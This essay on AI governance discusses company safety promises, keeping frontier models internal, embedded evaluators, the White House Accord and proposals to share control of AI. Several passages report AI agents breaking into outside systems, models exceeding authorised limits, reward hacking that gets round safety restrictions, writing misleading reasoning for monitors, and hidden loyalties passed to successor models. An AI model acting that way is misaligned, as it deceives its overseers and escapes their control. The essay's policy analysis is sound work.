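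Anthropic changed its policy openly, and it can make the usual argument that pausing would let less careful rivals get ahead. But a close race also tempts developers to cut corners, so the old promise to pause would have mattered most in the conditions where Anthropic now says it might not pause. Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it had made it only to itself. It announced Mythos Preview six weeks after the policy change.

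OpenAI was also late in notifying Australia of a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Delay tends to suit a company, which can use the time to investigate and prepare its explanation, but the people affected can't protect themselves until they know.

### Restraint that cost money

The companies have also restricted their models when doing so meant forgoing sales or delaying research. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to many customers in April but chose not to release it widely. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a more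 limited version fairly quickly and reviewed the other work case by case. It says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These decisions are evidence that safety staff can sometimes prevail over commercial pressure, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI acted selflessly. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a defective product, so OpenAI had a business reason not to sell it. The pause in research came after a break-in at another company, when OpenAI would have faced intense criticism for carrying on. Giving up something valuable without public scrutiny would be stronger evidence of selflessness, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

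Voluntary disclosure has similar limits. In July Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. It deserves credit for publishing this, but Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that its answers to his questions left out the results of follow-up experiments. Anthropic had told him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour, and he replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that claim while it withheld the logs.

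Even the best parts of this record concern what companies release, and they reveal little about how companies would use a model themselves. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it didn't have to give the model up. A shelved release should reassure people who worry mainly about terrorists or criminals, but it gives little reassurance about the company's own leaders.

### Keeping the best models inside the company

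*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, reported a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to release their most advanced models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the dispute said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

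The employees' main reason was that the models had become hard to control. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and gets a reward when it passes a test. A more capable model is better at getting the reward without doing the task properly, including by getting around its safety restrictions. Researchers used to catch some of this by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models now sometimes leave out the important reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

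Most of these claims come from anonymous employees, and nobody outside the companies can test the models. But the companies didn't dismiss the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed training one recent model to allow more time for security work.

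The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents showed that Anthropic's reply is right, which is a serious problem for the employees who want to keep models internal. Even if it were never released, a model that could deceive the people in charge of it would have access to the developer's computers and research, and could do a lot of harm there. Fear of losing control is a much better reason to stop training such models than to stop selling them.

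Keeping models internal would also concentrate power. At present a developer's lead is short, partly because rivals can study a model once it is on sale and train their own models on its answers. They couldn't do that with a model they had no access to, so open-weight models might fall further behind. That would help prevent terrorism, but it would leave fewer people able to resist a developer that misused its lead.

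A company that withholds its model still has to pay for its chips. The Axios report and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* both describe one idea, which is to give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. The developer might sell a drug design or a finished piece of software, for example, while keeping the model that produced it. Customers would get many of the benefits, but they couldn't use the model on a problem of their own if the company disapproved, and the company could use a tool they couldn't buy to compete with any of them.

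Users and independent researchers also find faults that a developer has missed, as Amazon's researchers did within days of Fable 5's release. If a developer never released its best model, far fewer people could look for a secret loyalty in it. Outsiders might first learn what the model could do from an accident, unless the developer let them test it.

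## Ways to share control without arming everyone

A developer that lets outsiders test its best model gives up some control over it without giving anyone a copy. Other proposals would share control through treaties, police forces, rival armies or published weights. We can compare these proposals by asking whose abuse each would stop, whether it would spread the capability to more people, and who would check whoever ends up in charge.

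### International control of the atomic bomb

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on how to prevent an arms race. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the committee's advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US government released in March 1946, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Banning bombs and sending inspectors wouldn't be enough, because the same plants can make fuel for a power station or explosive for a bomb, and an inspector would have to guess what the owners intended. Under the plan, only the authority could lawfully have an enrichment plant, so any other plant an inspector found would be a violation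 whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs, and they would probably have about a year before that government could use many bombs.

On paper this was a very good design. It would have restrained every government, including the American one, without giving any of them a bomb. The authority would have struggled to abuse its position because it would have had no army and its plants would have been on other people's land.

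Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding demands for swift punishment of violators and for an end to the permanent Security Council members' power to veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls later. Under Baruch's proposal, the Americans would have kept their monopoly while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have disarmed while Stalin could still build bombs in secret. A UN commission approved Baruch's version in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it got no further.

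The plan would probably have failed however well it was drafted. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Americans tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. Neither government trusted the other enough to be the weaker one during the changeover, and any plan for sharing a capability that one side already has will face the same difficulty.

Joint oversight of AI by several elected governments, which Amodei prefers, would face the same problem. The governments could check one another and stop any one company or government from acting alone. They could share decisions without each holding a copy of the weights. But China would be outside the group and would have much the same reason to build its own AI as Stalin had to build his own bomb. The democracies also don't share easily among themselves. When the American government cut off foreign users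 of Mythos 5 in June, it refused even Britain an exemption.

An authority for AI would also have a harder job than one for uranium, because if a government seized a copy of the model weights, nobody could be sure of getting every copy back. The hardware is less of a problem, since inspectors can find a datacentre at least as easily as an enrichment plant, and few companies make the best chips.

### Policing everybody

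Lilienthal's authority could have left most people alone, because very few people own enrichment plants. A weapon that people could make at home would require much more intrusive controls. Bostrom argues that general protection against inventions of this kind would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious and send help or police. He calculated that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

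Surveillance would do little to stop governments tempted to strike first, and an attacker could work from any country that declined to watch its own people. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He doesn't claim that either measure is desirable overall, since his paper leaves out many relevant considerations.

The main objection is that this system would give its operators most of what a would-be ruler needs. The general strike that defeated Kapp in 1920 had to be organised, and a government with Bostrom's tags could have arrested the organisers before anyone stopped work. It could also identify leakers and officers with doubts. The system would therefore protect people from lone attackers but make them much more vulnerable to the state, and if it covered the whole world, no free country would be left to help them.

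Errors would be a problem even under a decent government. If the software wrongly flagged the average person only once in a hundred years, it would still raise about 220,000 false alarms a day among eight billion people. Officers would have to ignore most of them or disrupt the lives of many innocent people.

The objection is weaker against Bostrom's more limited suggestions, which target the ability to kill without giving anyone much more power to rule. He mentions background checks on staff in some biological laboratories, licences for people who do biology at home, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. A government that knows who has ordered dangerous DNA learns very little about who its opponents are. Bostrom accepts that these measures offer only partial protection, and an insider like the suspected anthrax attacker might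 pass every check.

### Rules that bind the people in charge

Laboratory licences do not constrain a head of state or the head of an AI company, the people Forethought worries about most. It wants developers to put rules against helping with coups in both the document that describes how a model should behave and the contracts under which governments use it. Under these rules, models would follow the law and, when working on AI research, refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into a model.

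Auditors would then look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that trained it. They need all three because a loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive whose AI systems obeyed only him could tell them to build successors with a hidden loyalty to him. Those successors would design the next models, and one of those might eventually run an army's robots. By then he might be the only human who knew about the original instruction. Forethought also wants security that holds against senior executives, which is unusual because they can approve exceptions at most companies.

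Forethought argues that several institutions should have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has it to itself. A legislature or an auditor with a comparable model could check an executive's claims. This adds a few holders, but they are known organisations with their own security, so it is very different from giving the model to the public. Forethought also recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. It says countries should avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

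Buying an army's robots from several suppliers gives only limited protection against a coup. If three companies each supplied a third of the robots, a secret loyalty in one company's product would affect only that third, but a coup can succeed with much less than a third of an army. And if all the robots obeyed the same commander, having three suppliers would give no protection against that commander. The limit on what one person can command therefore matters more, although it is the rule a president would most want to waive.

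Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. It replies that one person can't remove all of them, that some become awkward to remove once people understand their purpose, and that some leaders won't consider a coup unless an easy opportunity arises. It also argues that leaders who don't know who will hold power next have a reason to support the rules now. I find that last argument convincing for a politician who expects to lose an election someday, but not for one who intends to keep power whatever the result.

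### Outside evaluators in AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies have since started letting evaluators in, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can study the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access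 In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports.

| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
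| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approved models, documents and researchers | Findings for the company and the public |

The limits on talking to staff are probably the most serious. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,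 and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee who needed the company's approval to discuss a problem with most colleagues, and couldn't read their messages, would have trouble doing the job.

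The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Even with perfect access to OpenAI, evaluators could miss an attempt to seize power, because they mostly look for models that misbehave. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. A model that faithfully helped its developer's chief executive gain power over the government would pass, since it would be doing what its developer intended. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more promising here because METR can also report on the company's practices. To catch such an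 attempt, evaluators would need to see who uses the best models inside the company and for what.

The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. But an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may still worry that the company won't invite it back.

### Whistleblowers and compulsory audits

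Employees may know things that no evaluator thinks to ask about. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who discovered a secret project would have to rely on other laws.

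Before OpenAI announced its assessors, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on evaluators. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, but they may discourage other employees from complaining.

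Whistleblower laws work against executives as well as careless staff, and they don't spread dangerous capabilities as long as people report to officials who can keep a secret. But they need a human witness. Forethought warns that a company could use AI to develop weapons without employing anyone who might object, so these laws would protect less as AI took over more of the research.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which don't depend on an insider deciding to speak up, and a company can't drop a state law the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But the quality of a compulsory audit still depends on the auditor's independence. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts in 2000 while earning about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. AI audits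 will probably need similar oversight, because a company that pays its auditor can also replace it.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments and notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

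Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring worked. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed the problems.

A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and largely decide what is tested. The board committee may be weak where one person controls the shareholders' votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because that person can replace the directors on it. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws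 or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

The White House has followed up on the Accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that task force members and the companies agreed on when they met on 3 December. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description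 of the Accord as nonbinding. The deadlines don't change that, but they make it easier to see which companies have broken a promise.

OpenAI has cited the Accord as one reason for its new assessments, so the commitments already seem to have had some effect. But they concern whether a company's controls work as intended, and they don't limit what its leaders may do with a model that works perfectly.

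States can legally compel companies to act, whereas the Accord relies on goodwill. California sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents or change what it does. But courts usually act after the harm, which is adequate for a data breach but too late if a coup has already succeeded.

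### Deterrence between states

A government that controlled the best AI could ignore its own courts but might still worry about other governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of rivals could stop any country from using AI to dominate the rest.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to AI that would give it lasting superiority, its rivals would have strong reason to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing datacentres. Each state knows its own project is just as vulnerable, which should deter it from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and they want states to make it more stable by explaining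 in advance what would provoke an attack and by building datacentres away from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, so their strategy doesn't rely on spreading the capability.

Critics have pointed to several differences from nuclear deterrence. Satellites can detect a missile launch but not whether a training run has produced something decisive. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, so bombing one datacentre might delay it by only a few weeks. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this version requires a state to attack first, in peacetime, based on an intelligence report about software. If the report were wrong, one nuclear power would have bombed another without cause.

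These are strong objections to relying on sabotage. The weaker claim, that a country racing for dominance should expect its rivals to interfere, is hard to dispute. Whether or not it works, deterrence between states does not protect citizens from their own ruler, and a permanent state of alert would give him an excuse to tighten his control.

### Spreading defences before weapons

Some people would rather give ordinary citizens the means to protect themselves. Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to do this. It prevents some abuses, because a developer can't cut off a hospital that already has the file or quietly change the model for everybody at once. Outsiders can also examine the model for hidden behaviour. But nobody can recall the file from someone who wants to build a weapon, and it gives citizens little strength against a government or company with far more chips. For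 the most dangerous models, publishing the weights therefore adds a lot of risk from small groups while providing only a fairly weak check on large ones.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that technologies differ in whether they help attackers or defenders, and that people should speed up the defensive ones. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, software that is hard to hack, and tools that help people judge what they read. He thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and cites Switzerland, where mountains helped small communities resist larger powers.

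Air filters are among the safest defences to hand out. They protect people against a plague whoever releases it, they can't kill anyone, and no central authority has to run them. They make anyone able to release a plague less likely to cause a catastrophe, without taking anything away from that person. But they do nothing against an army of drones, and other defences can help attackers. A program that finds flaws in a hospital's software will find them for an attacker too, which is why Glasswing gave defenders a head start. A missile shield that only one country had would let it attack without fearing retaliation.

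Buterin doesn't think defence will always be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he preferred to start by making people legally liable for harm done with AI. As a stronger fallback, he described a way to slow AI down worldwide in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one country or company by switching off only its rivals.

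That rule cleverly addresses the worry about who checks the controller, because the bodies would gain the power to stop AI but not to use it. Any one of them could still threaten to stop everyone's AI by refusing to sign. Governments would also have to agree to the scheme before an emergency and replace or modify the chips already in use, so they would need much of the trust that was missing in 1946.

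### A balance of power

Dean Ball argues that the aim should be a balance of power, rather than gathering control in one place or scattering it as widely as possible. He borrows the idea from the founders of the United States, who compared their constitution to a solar system, where planets and moons of very different sizes hold one another in place. By this standard, a world where any malicious person could easily harm millions is out of balance, and so is one where a few companies control the economy or the tools people use to express themselves.

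He puts individual freedom first, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and thinks people who misuse AI should answer for it. He accepts that a few serious risks require collective action, but wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible. He thinks others should be able to trace an AI system to a responsible person or organisation when it endangers bystanders or their property, but that people should be able to use AI anonymously in many other settings. Car number plates work a little like this, since most drivers stay anonymous unless they crash.

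Ball works for OpenAI, though he says the views are his own. A rule that collective action should stay modest would suit his employer. The difficult part of applying it is deciding which risks count as serious. Tracing an attack afterwards would also do little to limit the harm if the attack was a plague.

Others want much firmer public control. In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that democracies fund a network of nonprofit laboratories to work on the most dangerous AI, with several governments overseeing the network so that no company or single state could take it over. A 2025 public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A ban would deal with both dangers if everyone obeyed it. Enforcing it would take inspectors with access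 to datacentres in every major country, and someone to control those inspectors.

Ball's own favourite quotation gives this side some support. James Madison doubted that "parchment barriers" would hold back people who wanted power, and the Accord is such a barrier, since it gives no one the authority to make a company comply. Madison proposed instead to give separate offices enough power to resist one another. For AI, that might mean an agency that can stop a company's project, a court that can quickly overrule the agency, and a legislature with enough expertise to question both. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June took effect without any such check.
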